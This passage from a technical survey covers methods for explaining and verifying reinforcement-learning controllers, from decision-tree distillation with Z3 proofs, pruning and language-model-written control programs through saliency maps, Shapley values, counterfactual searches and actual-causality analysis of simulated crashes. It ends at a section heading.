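A proof about a controller's behaviour over time requires the rules of its environment, which were not available for Atari Pong, so Bastani and colleagues built a toy version. A ball moves without friction in a box 30 units wide and 20 high. It bounces off the top, the sides and an 8-unit paddle at the bottom, and the game is lost if it reaches the bottom anywhere else. The state consists of two numbers for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. At each step the controller moves the paddle left or right or leaves it where it is. A trained network and a VIPER copy with only 31 nodes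 both kept the ball in play for the full 250 steps in 50 test games.

The researchers wanted to prove that the tree never loses. Since a game can go on forever, they looked for a finite claim that implies this: whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the box, it returns there within 40 steps. Each return counts as a new start, so the claim applies again. They chose 40 because they assumed a vertical speed of at least 1, and at that speed the ball travels twice the box's height in at most 40 steps.

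The next step was to write the game as linear constraints. Each test in the tree compares a number with a threshold, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces. The state space therefore divides into regions $S_1, \dots, S_k$, and within each region the next state is a linear function of the current one:

$$s_{t-1} \in S_i \;\Rightarrow\; s_t = \beta_i^{\top} s_{t-1}$$

There is one such constraint for every region and every time step. Bastani and colleagues added the conditions that the ball starts in the upper half and fails to return in time. They then gave all the constraints to Z3, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. If no such numbers exist, the tree is safe for all of the infinitely many starting positions. If Z3 finds some, they describe a lost game step by step.

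Z3 found a starting position close to the screen's edge from which the ball can get past the paddle, which swings back and forth instead of settling under the ball. This failure had not appeared in fifty test games, all of which were perfect.

The researchers examined the counterexample by hand and found a region of the state space in which the tree took a clearly bad action. They tried two repairs. One added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region. The other lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9 without changing the tree. After either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, and every check took less than five seconds.

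This small example covers detection, diagnosis and repair, but the diagnosis applies only to the tree. The original network did not lose from the starting position that Z3 found, so copying the network into a tree had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues note that they could not know whether the network had other faults.

Their proof for a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, required more simplification. A three-node tree earned the maximum reward, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that it keeps the pole up for the first ten time steps under a linear approximation of the physics. In a variant of the task, the network and its copy both earned the maximum reward, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling at the upright position. The researchers obtained a provably stable tree only by copying a classical controller instead of the network.

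### From a failed proof to a patch

A person can correct a 31-node tree by hand. Kresse and colleagues automate correction for controllers that are too large to read. They use a type of network that engineers can train in the usual way and then convert exactly into a circuit of true-or-false operations. The circuit divides the state space into finitely many cells and assigns one action to each. Because the circuit is an exact conversion of the controller rather than an imitation, anything proved about the circuit also holds for the controller.

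The verifier takes boxes of possible starting states and calculates where the controller could take them, overestimating the range so that it doesn't miss a reachable state. When a box might reach an unsafe state, the verifier looks for another action that keeps the box safe for one step. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action that keeps the machine safe for two steps, and so on.

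Patches can conflict, because two dangerous situations may fall into the same cell and need different actions. The program therefore looks for a set of changes that satisfies all the requirements together, then resumes verification from the earliest step they affect. If it can't find one, it reports "unknown". Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe over the horizon checked, given a sound model of the dynamics. The procedure repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks: adaptive cruise control, docking and driving.

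### How readable the copies are

Bastani and colleagues also copied a network that controls HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, into a tree with 9,757 nodes. A computer can process such a tree, but nobody will read all of it. Researchers have therefore tried to measure readability and make the trees smaller.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 copies of trained networks in four forms: linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, "oblique" trees whose tests combine several variables, and very small neural networks. They rewrote the policies as plain Python programs without loops or array operations, because optimised software makes it hard to tell how much calculation a policy needs. They used the time each program took to compute one action to represent the effort of working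 out a single decision by hand, and its size in bytes to represent the effort of reading the whole policy.

The two measures can disagree. Trees did better than small neural networks on time because each decision follows only one path through the tree, but a small network could do better on size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between reward and readability was a small network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for Pong. No people took part in the study. Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, but neither measure shows whether an engineer would notice a dangerous rule.

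The study also found that behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on both sets of tasks where the researchers tried it. On simple control problems the copies almost always matched the originals, but on simulated robots and Atari games they did worse on average. In the game Seaquest, which has 180 state variables, no copy reached the score that counts as solving it.

**Pruning** makes an existing tree smaller. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) count how often each node is used while the tree controls the machine, and remove the least-used nodes in batches. They run the tree again after each removal. If the reward has fallen too far, they split the batch in half and try again, which isolates the nodes that matter. They record each accepted change, so a reader can see what was removed and how it affected the reward. In one spacecraft-landing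 task, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 236.5 on average and a pruned tree with 32 leaves scored 206.4, although the scores varied widely between episodes.

Removing rarely used nodes is risky because some may encode emergency rules. Suppose a tree for the cart has a branch for displaced pallets. If no pallet is displaced in the test runs, removing the branch doesn't change the reward, and the edit passes the check. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, but their check can catch a harmful removal only if it lowers the reward in the episodes they run.

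When engineers have a model of the environment, they can calculate the effect of each simplification instead of sampling it. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, present a tool that computes an optimal controller from such a model and then builds a small tree whose performance is within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the optimum:

$$\left| V^{\text{tree}}(s_0) - V^{\text{optimal}}(s_0) \right| \le \varepsilon$$

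where $s_0$ is the starting state and $V$ is, for example, the probability of reaching a goal safely. The tool leaves out states that the controller never reaches and states in which the choice makes no difference. It then tries bolder cuts, and a model checker tests the resulting tree before the tool returns it.

In the paper's example, a robot on a hillside must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding south. An exact tree for the optimal controller has 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states reduces it to 21, and allowing $\varepsilon = 0.001$ reduces it to 5. Under the 5-node tree, the robot goes up to the top border, then right, then down. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the tool produced trees of at most 15 nodes for 30 of 38 test problems. The largest reduction, from 171,373 nodes to 1, was for a problem in which almost none of the choices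 affected the property in question.

The margin must be chosen carefully when $V$ measures safety. If the best possible controller has a collision probability of 0.001, then $\varepsilon = 0.01$ allows a tree with a probability of 0.011, eleven times as high. The hillside robot's five-node rule involves this kind of trade, because going up first exposes the robot to repeated slides into an obstacle that the optimal controller would avoid.

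A decision tree often repeats the same sequence of tests in several branches, so storing each repeated part only once can also save space. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) merge these duplicates, producing a diagram in which several branches lead into one shared part. This requires the tests to appear in the same order on every path. Merging reduced one controller from 8,648 decision nodes to 344. Across 25 controllers, the diagrams were 16% smaller than the trees on average, but eight were the same size and nine were larger.

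### Control programs written by a language model

Engineers can also skip the network and search directly for a readable program. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to write controllers for hot steel rolling, in which a mill flattens a heated slab over several passes. For each pass, the controller chooses how much to reduce the thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The model wrote a short Python function and revised it using detailed results from a simulator. The best program scored 55.5 on the eight scenarios used in the search, compared with 41.0 for a simple handwritten program.

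The researchers then audited 174 of these programs. Z3 proved three safety properties for every one: the program never rolls the slab thinner than the target, never exceeds the permitted reduction, and never outputs a negative reduction. But the best program failed to finish in 5 of 42 scenarios outside the range used in the search.

Because the program is readable, Siboni and colleagues could trace one of these failures to a few lines of code. The task was to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. The program got it to 5.400015 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove. The rule for the finishing pass applies only if the remainder is within the mill's limit, which was 3.4 mm for that pass, so the rule did not apply. Instead, another rule had the program request a reduction of 0.5 mm, which the simulator ignores because it is less than 1 mm. Nothing changed, so the program repeated the request until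 the episode ended.

All three proved properties hold throughout this failure, since a slab that has stopped getting thinner cannot become too thin. The researchers had not required the program to make progress, but they give a one-line property that would have caught the fault. The audit also left out the forces on the equipment. In 81 test cases, the best program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 times for the hand-written program.

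The audit software also had faults that produced wrong results. Its translator from Python to logic kept outdated values for code it could not translate. As a result, Z3 "proved" a fourth property for 63 programs, including the best one, using a thickness reduction that never changed. After the researchers fixed the translator, Z3 could not prove this property for any program. A separate error made 22 programs appear to violate properties they satisfied.

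### Whether a proof about the copy covers the original

Suppose a copy agrees with the original network in 99% of steps. If disagreements occur independently, the chance that the two agree throughout an episode of 200 steps is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

In the other 87% of episodes, the network and its copy choose different actions at least once. From then on they may be in different states, and the proof about the copy no longer applies to the network.

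Independence is only a convenient assumption, but a bound without it is not much help. Imagine the copy and the original starting in the same state, with chance events affecting both in the same way. Until they first disagree, their episodes are identical. The original can therefore violate the property only if the copy does or if the two disagree at some point, which gives

$$p_{\text{original}} \le p_{\text{copy}} + H\varepsilon$$

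where $p$ is the probability of a violation, $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the average share of steps with a disagreement. With 99% agreement over 200 steps, $H\varepsilon$ is 2. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, studied teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while searching for targets on a grid. They copied each drone's network into a tree of about 1,800 decision nodes, with 97.9% agreement on test data, and translated the trees into a model for a probabilistic model checker. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety, and their calculated collision probability was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. These results don't guarantee that the original networks are safe. If the trees and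 networks disagree in 2.1% of steps, the upper bound on the networks' collision probability over 200 steps is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee a probability below 1% for the networks, the trees would have to agree with them in more than 99.996% of steps.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes. Drones collided in 0.2% of them, and results for the safety properties they compared were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees'. The gap was 4.4 points for one performance goal. The researchers attribute the close match on safety to where the disagreements occurred. Only 7% occurred where another drone was close enough to risk a collision, while 68% occurred where a drone had at least three neighbours within communication range.

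This is good evidence about the networks, but it comes from the 10,000 simulated episodes, which would have given the same collision rate without the trees. The trees add something that people can inspect, and Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. All the tests used random starting positions, and the agreement could be lower if the drones started in a tight cluster. Even for the trees, 0.3% is an estimate and not a guaranteed maximum, because the calculation uses recorded data to represent how neighbouring drones behave.

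The usual reply is to deploy the copy, so that the proof covers the controller in use. What matters then is how well the tree performs. The following table compares average rewards, with the first two rows from Bastani and colleagues and the others from Ringer and Tokic before pruning:

| Task | Network | Tree | Size of tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 nodes |
| HalfCheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 nodes |
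| HalfCheetah, stronger network | 8,898 | 5,023 | at most 1,024 leaves |
| Walker2d (a walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 | at most 1,024 leaves |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 | at most 1,024 leaves |

In Pong the tree loses no reward, and in Lunar Lander it earns more than the network it was trained to imitate. For the two robots, a tree limited to 1,024 leaves loses roughly half of the reward. The tree in the second row loses only 4%, but it is far too large to read in full. An engineer who wants a proof can use a tree of that size, but one who wants to understand the controller has to accept worse performance or choose an easier task.

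Deploying the copy doesn't remove the faults it inherited. A faithful copy of the cart's network hits the same misplaced pallets, but an engineer who reads it may notice that it never tests the distance to the pallet. Readable game agents have similarly revealed reliance on a wrong cue. The copy may also need different inputs from the original. The tree that Bastani and colleagues made for Atari Pong used numbers for the position and motion of the ball and the player's paddle, while the original network used the screen image. A proof about such a tree assumes that these numbers are correct.

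## Changing the input to see what changes the action

Investigators can test a network directly, without copying it, by altering an observation and checking whether the network still chooses the same action. Moving the stripe 4 metres nearer made the warehouse cart brake, while moving the pallet made no difference. Because these tests use the original controller, they avoid the risk that a copy behaves differently. The hard part is choosing which alterations to try and interpreting the results.

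### Saliency maps and SARFA

A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most influence an action. To make one by perturbation, a program changes one feature at a time, for example by blurring a patch of a game screen or removing a chess piece. It then runs the network again and scores the feature by how much the output moved. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, discuss two earlier ways of scoring. Greydanus and colleagues measured the change in the whole policy or in the estimated value of the state. Iyer and colleagues measured the drop in the Q-value of the chosen action $\hat{a}$ between the original state $s$ and the altered state $s'$:

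$$S = Q(s,\hat{a}) - Q(s',\hat{a})$$

Both methods can highlight features that have nothing to do with the action. In one chess position, white moves a bishop to trap black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in this, but removing it makes all of white's moves worse, so both methods mark it as important. Removing a certain black pawn changes the policy by making a different bishop move more attractive, so Greydanus's method also marks the pawn.

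SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), the method that Puri and colleagues propose, makes two corrections. It first converts the Q-values into shares and measures how much of its share the chosen action loses:

$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

If an alteration lowers every Q-value equally, $\Delta p$ is 0. SARFA then calculates shares among the other actions only and measures how far they shift, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$. The final score is low if $\Delta p$ is low or the shift is large:

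$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Suppose a vehicle brakes because its Q-values are 3 for braking, 1 for keeping speed and 1 for swerving. Removing a feature could have these effects:

| Effect of the removal | New Q-values | Drop in Q for braking | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action gets worse | 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only braking gets worse | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
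| Only swerving gets better | 3, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The first row corresponds to the white queen, which SARFA correctly ignores. The third corresponds to the black pawn, where the correction is only partial. With two alternatives that start out equal, $K$ cannot fall below about 0.59. The penalty can be much stronger in chess, where there are dozens of other moves. The scores also depend on the units of the reward, because multiplying all rewards by ten changes the shares.

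Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA scored 0.92 at ranking the marked pieces above the others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it beat both earlier methods. This score measures agreement with human experts, and the chess program could have chosen a move for other reasons. They list three limits of SARFA: removing pieces cannot reveal the importance of an empty square, some removals produce impossible positions, and changing features one at a time ignores how they interact.

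### Testing the stories that maps suggest

A saliency map can suggest an explanation of what an agent is doing, and changing the input can test that explanation. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and good agents often open a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel is bright on saliency maps, which suggests that the agent aims at it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested this explanation by moving the bricks sideways, along with the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed about equally bright. Instead, it became dimmer when they moved it left and brighter when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

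Their second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character. They reset the displayed score every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. This confirmed that the network depended on the score, as the map had suggested. But the score's brightness on the map changed in nearly the same way over time in every condition, so it couldn't be used to predict which change would lower the reward most.

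Atrey and colleagues also found no consistent relation over 1,000 frames of Amidar between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness on the saliency map, although enemies had seemed to brighten as they approached, which suggested that the agent was responding to nearby threats. Moving the enemies nearer or farther away barely changed their brightness.

Such tests were rare. In 11 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them. A testable hypothesis states which object is salient, what the agent has learned about it, and what behaviour results. For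 the cart, one such hypothesis is that the stripe is salient because the network has learned to estimate its distance, so the cart will brake 8 metres before the stripe wherever the stripe is placed.

SARFA scores are open to the same objection. They are more specific to the action, but they still come from altering pixels or pieces, often in ways the game would never produce.

### Sharing credit between inputs

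Changing one feature at a time can also miss a cue completely. Suppose a better cart brakes when either the stripe or the pallet is within 8 metres. The two normally appear together, so if one is removed, the other still triggers the brakes, and both get a score of zero.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by considering every combination of features. Let $v(C)$ be the probability of the action when the controller knows only the features in the set $C$. With two features, the credit for the first is its average contribution when it arrives first and when it arrives second:

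$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big) + \big(v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big)\Big]$$

Shapley values are the only way to share credit among input features that satisfies four conditions. The credits add up to the total effect, features with equal contributions get equal credit, a feature that never contributes gets none, and the credits for a mixture of two policies are the weighted average of the credits for each.

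A trained controller normally receives all its inputs, so somebody has to decide what it would do without one. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, compare two answers. The conditional approach averages the policy over the states that match the known features. The marginal approach fills in the missing features with values from any state. The choice matters a great deal for the original cart, which brakes only for the stripe. Suppose its record consists of three equally common states, with the stripe and pallet both at 16, 12 or 8 metres. The credit for braking at 8 metres is then:

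| Approach | Nothing known | Stripe known | Pallet known | Both known | Credit to stripe | Credit to pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Marginal | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

The conditional approach gives the pallet as much credit as the stripe, because in these records the stripe's distance can be inferred from the pallet's. An engineer could wrongly conclude that the cart responds to pallets. The marginal approach correctly gives the pallet no credit.

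Beechey and colleagues mostly use the conditional approach, because the marginal one can give the network combinations of inputs that never occur, and the network's response to them is hard to interpret. But a safety investigation may need an unfamiliar combination. One of the mixtures here, with the pallet at 8 metres and the stripe at 12, is the state in which the cart made its last avoidable mistake.

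The framework also explains behaviour and outcomes separately. In one example, a vehicle turns right at a junction because of a road sign, although the left turn is just as short. The sign therefore contributes to the behaviour but not to the outcome. At the next junction, a wrong turn leads off the map, and the expected reward is 9 with the sign and 4 with a random guess. The sign therefore contributes 5 to the outcome, or 2.5 each for the direction and the distance printed on it if the vehicle can use either one. Beechey and colleagues calculate this by hiding features from the controller in that one state and letting it see everything in all other states.

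Shapley values applied to a controller's value estimates can give no credit to features that its choice of action depends on. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives an example from noughts and crosses, in which the opponent has two marks in a row and the agent has to block. A perfect player always draws against this opponent, so the predicted reward is the same in every position and the two marks get no credit, even though ignoring them would lose the game.

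The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. A robot with 180 distance readings has more than 10⁵⁴ combinations, so calculating Shapley values exactly is impossible. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to estimate them instead.

### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual state is a complete alternative observation, similar to the original, in which the controller acts differently. It is easier to test than a heat map because it makes a definite prediction. The usual method is to look for the closest state $x'$ that produces an action in some target set $B$:

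$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(x') \in B$$

The numerically closest state that changes the action may be meaningless, however. Remman and Lekkas (2025), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, studied a small wheeled robot that measures distances with a laser in 180 directions. They asked what would make it reverse while driving between two walls toward a goal. Neighbouring readings usually come from the same object, so a general-purpose tool that altered the readings separately produced noise. Remman and Lekkas instead placed imaginary circles and rectangles in the scene and calculated what the laser would measure. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best candidates, searched for an arrangement that would produce the requested action. The results looked like real surroundings,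 and the researchers could rebuild them with cardboard boxes.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four methods on a simulated bike-sharing scheme, in which a controller moves bikes between five stations. One method trains a network to generate counterfactuals. After about 16 hours of training, it generated each one in less than a millisecond, but 18% broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. The other three methods search through states that the controller could reach, or could have reached by acting differently earlier. All their results were plausible, but each took between 35 and 191 seconds. These methods also require a simulator that can return to any chosen state.

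### STACHE: the region around a decision

None of these searches guarantees that a closer counterfactual doesn't exist. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, published a method in December 2025 that does, for deterministic policies in environments with discrete states. The user describes each state by a list of factors. Some are numerical, such as a position, and others are categorical, such as a colour. The distance between two states is

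$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in \text{numerical}} |x_j - x'_j| \;+\; \sum_{j \in \text{categorical}} \mathbf{1}[x_j \neq x'_j]$$

States at distance 1 are neighbours. The explanation of an action has two parts. The *robustness region* contains every state that can be reached from the original through neighbouring states that all have the same action as the original. The *minimal counterfactuals* are the closest states in which the action is different.

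The program finds both with a breadth-first search, which examines states in order of their distance from the start:

1. Put the original state in a queue.
2. Take the next state from the queue and ask the policy for its action.
3. If the action is the same as the original one, add the state to the region and put its unvisited neighbours in the queue.
4. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and do not search beyond it.
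5. When the queue is empty, keep the recorded counterfactuals with the smallest distance.

A faster version stops after checking all states at the same distance as the first counterfactual it finds. It still finds every minimal counterfactual but maps only part of the region.

At second 1, the stripe is 12 metres from the cart and the pallet is 8 metres away. Suppose both distances can take whole values from 0 to 16 metres, while the speed stays at 4 metres per second. The cart keeps its speed whenever the stripe is more than 8 metres away, so the region covers 8 stripe distances and all 17 pallet distances, or 136 states. The only minimal counterfactual puts the stripe at 8 metres. The fault is easy to see because the region includes states in which the cart keeps going with a pallet 1 metre ahead.

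Elashkin and Grumberg followed a simulated taxi through training. The taxi drives on a 5 × 5 grid, collects a passenger at one of four landmarks and delivers them to another. The four factors are its row, its column, the passenger's location and the destination.

| Situation | Stage of training | Action | Size of region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is at the passenger's location | Untrained | North, into a wall | 9 |
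| | Halfway | Pick up | 3 |
| | Finished | Pick up | 3 |
| Taxi has to drive to the passenger | Halfway | North (wrong) | 1 |
| | Finished | South (correct) | 125 |

In the first situation, small changes sent the untrained taxi in arbitrary directions. After training, the region contained only states that differed in destination, which doesn't matter for a pickup. Moving the taxi or the passenger made the taxi drive instead, as it should. In the second situation, the region grew from one state to a quarter of the 500 states, because the trained taxi heads south for many combinations of passenger and destination.

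A small region can therefore be a sign of precision or of confusion. Elashkin and Grumberg interpret the region of 3 as mastery. In another task, where an agent walks across an empty room, they interpret a region of 2 as brittleness, because moving the agent by one cell made it turn instead of walking on. Both interpretations require knowing the right action. The cart's large region would look like stability if judged only by its size. The diagnosis depends on which factors the controller ignores and whether it can safely ignore them.

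The choice of factors also determines what counts as a small change. Moving the taxi by one cell and moving the passenger to the opposite corner of the grid both have a distance of 1. The exact search has to query the policy for every state in the region, which becomes impractical in large environments. Elashkin and Grumberg also caution that counterfactuals built from raw pixels may be hard to interpret.

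### Inputs that force an action

A verifier can cover infinitely many states without visiting them one by one. It is a program that proves whether any input within given limits can make a network produce a given output. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, use one to find a set of inputs $E$ that is sufficient for an action:

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \big(x_i = s_i \text{ for all } i \in E\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(x) = \pi(s)$$

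As long as the inputs in $E$ keep their values, the action stays the same whatever values the other inputs take. The simplest algorithm for finding $E$ starts with all inputs fixed and frees them one at a time. An input stays free if the verifier proves that the action cannot change, and otherwise the algorithm fixes it again. The resulting set is *minimal*, because freeing any other input could change the action, but a different set may be smaller.

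For the cart at second 1, the distance to the stripe is sufficient for keeping speed, so the cart would keep its speed with a pallet at any distance, including 1 metre. If an action is dangerous near an obstacle, a sufficient set that omits the obstacle therefore proves a fault. Such a set doesn't prove that the controller ignores the obstacle in every situation, since *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that one decision can have several minimal sets. The better cart brakes for either cue, so on an ordinary day the stripe alone is sufficient for braking, and so is the pallet alone. An engineer who saw only the set containing the stripe could wrongly conclude that this cart ignores pallets.

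Bassan and colleagues extend the idea to runs of several steps. The steps are linked by the rules of the environment, so fixing an input once may also fix it later. If the target stands still, for example, its position at step 1 determines its position at step 2. Taking these links into account gives smaller explanations but makes the proof harder. The fastest of their methods that guarantees the smallest possible set works indirectly. It collects small groups of inputs whose alteration can change an action, then finds the smallest set that includes at least one input from every group. These are the results for finding the smallest sets in runs of up to 14 steps on a grid, with averages over the solved cases:

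| Method | Cases solved | Average time | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps in one proof | 29.8% | 405 s | 14 |
| Each step separately, ignoring links | 98.3% | 4 s | 35 |
| Step by step, with links | 17.9% | 1,396 s | 7 |
| From groups that can change an action | 99.7% | 39 s | 7 |

In one 8-step run, 5 of the 64 input values were enough to force the agent along its whole path. Four were from the start of the run, and the fifth was a sensor reading at the sixth step. Most of the obstacle sensor readings could have been different without changing the path, as long as they followed the modelled rules of the grid. An engineer might want to test that path with new obstacles.

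Bassan and colleagues also had two popular approximate methods, LIME and SHAP, choose the same number of inputs. The chosen sets often failed to force the actions, and failed more often in longer runs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports a similar result for two other sampling-based methods, whose sets were truly sufficient in at most 25% of cases.

The guarantees so far cover only very small networks. The grid agents had two layers of 8 neurons, and the controllers for a wheeled robot had two layers of 32 and only 9 inputs. Later work has made the proofs faster. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* starts with a simplified version of the network and refines it as needed. *FAME* (2026) removes the need to choose the order in which inputs are freed, an order that affects both the running time and the size of the result. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses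 results from earlier, similar queries to the verifier. These improvements apply to single decisions, so explanations over many steps remain harder to obtain.

### From a cue to a goal

Proving that the cart responds to the stripe doesn't establish what it has learned to do. It may stop for anything yellow, and checking this would require repainting the stripe or putting another yellow object in the aisle. If the state consists only of two distances, neither STACHE nor a verifier can run this test, because the state doesn't include colour. Beechey and colleagues (2023) similarly warn that a Shapley value measures how much a feature contributed, and that any explanation of why it contributed is a hypothesis that needs its own test.

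Most of these methods also explain only the action, not its consequences. At second 2, they would show that the cart brakes for the stripe, but not that it brakes too late. The proofs of Bassan and colleagues cover several steps, but they establish which actions will follow, not whether those actions are safe. Shapley values for outcomes include later events, but only as an average reward. To find out whether a different action would have prevented a particular collision, an investigator has to change the action and let the episode run on.

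## Re-running failures to find their causes

To find the cause of a crash, investigators can remove objects from the scene or events from the controller's training, repeat the whole run in a simulator, and check whether the crash still happens.

### Sufficient and necessary explanations

In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons for explaining a failure. Engineers may want to reproduce it, for example to get more test cases of a rare crash, or to prevent it. These goals call for different sets of objects.

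Let $V$ be all the obstacles in the scene, and let $\text{out}(C)$ be the outcome when the simulator keeps only the obstacles in $C$. A *sufficient explanation* is a set $S$ that reproduces the original outcome by itself. A *necessary explanation* is a set $N$ whose removal changes the outcome:

$$\text{out}(S) = \text{out}(V), \qquad \text{out}(V \setminus N) \neq \text{out}(V)$$

Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set has the same effect.

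The outcome includes which obstacle the car hits. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) give an example of why this matters in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (a cyber-physical system is a machine under software control). After they removed an obstacle, the car still crashed, but in a different place, so the remaining obstacles explained a different accident. They also exclude obstacles that the car had not observed before the crash, since these could not have influenced its steering.

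In the main example of Yaacov and colleagues, a car hits obstacle 6. The re-runs come out as follows:

| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | yes |
| Only 1 and 3 | no |
| All except 3 | yes |
| All except 1 | yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | no |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, because they reproduce the crash and no smaller part of the set does. Removing obstacle 3 from the full scene doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so these two are a necessary explanation. They can't reproduce the crash alone, because the crash is a collision with obstacle 6. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent this particular crash, but the researchers consider that answer uninteresting.

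Knowing which obstacles are enough to cause the crash doesn't tell an engineer which removals would prevent it, or vice versa. An engineer who knows only that obstacles 3, 5 and 6 suffice has no reason to suspect obstacle 1, and one who knows only that removing 1 and 3 prevents the crash can't tell that obstacle 5 played a part. Even a complete list of sufficient sets would identify the removals that work only if adding an obstacle could never prevent a crash. In that case, a removal would work exactly when it took at least one obstacle from every sufficient set. But a car steers around the obstacles it detects, so an extra one may turn it away from the one it would have hit. Someone therefore has to re-run the full scene without the suspected obstacles.

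### Actual causality and responsibility

The definitions come from the theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of particular past events instead of general tendencies. Elimelech and colleagues illustrate it with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest, where one match is enough to start a fire. Removing only one match would not have prevented the fire, but actual causality still counts both arsonists as causes. Obstacles 1 and 3 both count as causes for the same reason.

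The theory also has a measure of how much each element contributed. The *degree of responsibility* of an obstacle $v$ is

$$\text{resp}(v) = \frac{1}{|N_v|}$$

where $N_v$ is the smallest necessary explanation that contains $v$. If there is none, the responsibility is 0. An obstacle whose removal prevents the crash by itself has a responsibility of 1, while obstacles 1 and 3 have 1/2 each.

Like Shapley values, responsibility is impractical to calculate exactly. A scene with 19 obstacles has 524,288 subsets, each of which needs its own simulation. Yaacov and colleagues therefore estimate responsibility from a small sample and use it to decide what to try first:

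1. Run the crash scene and list the obstacles that the car observed and that engineers could move.
2. Remove random groups of these obstacles and re-run the scene each time.
3. Keep the groups whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any group that contains a smaller successful one.
4. Score each obstacle by the smallest remaining group it belongs to, using the formula above.
5. Remove the highest-scoring obstacle, then the top two, then the top three, until the outcome changes.
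6. Search within the removed obstacles for a smaller set that still works.

If removing all the movable obstacles would change the outcome, the algorithm always finds a necessary explanation. A poor estimate of responsibility only makes the search longer.

### How many simulations the search saves

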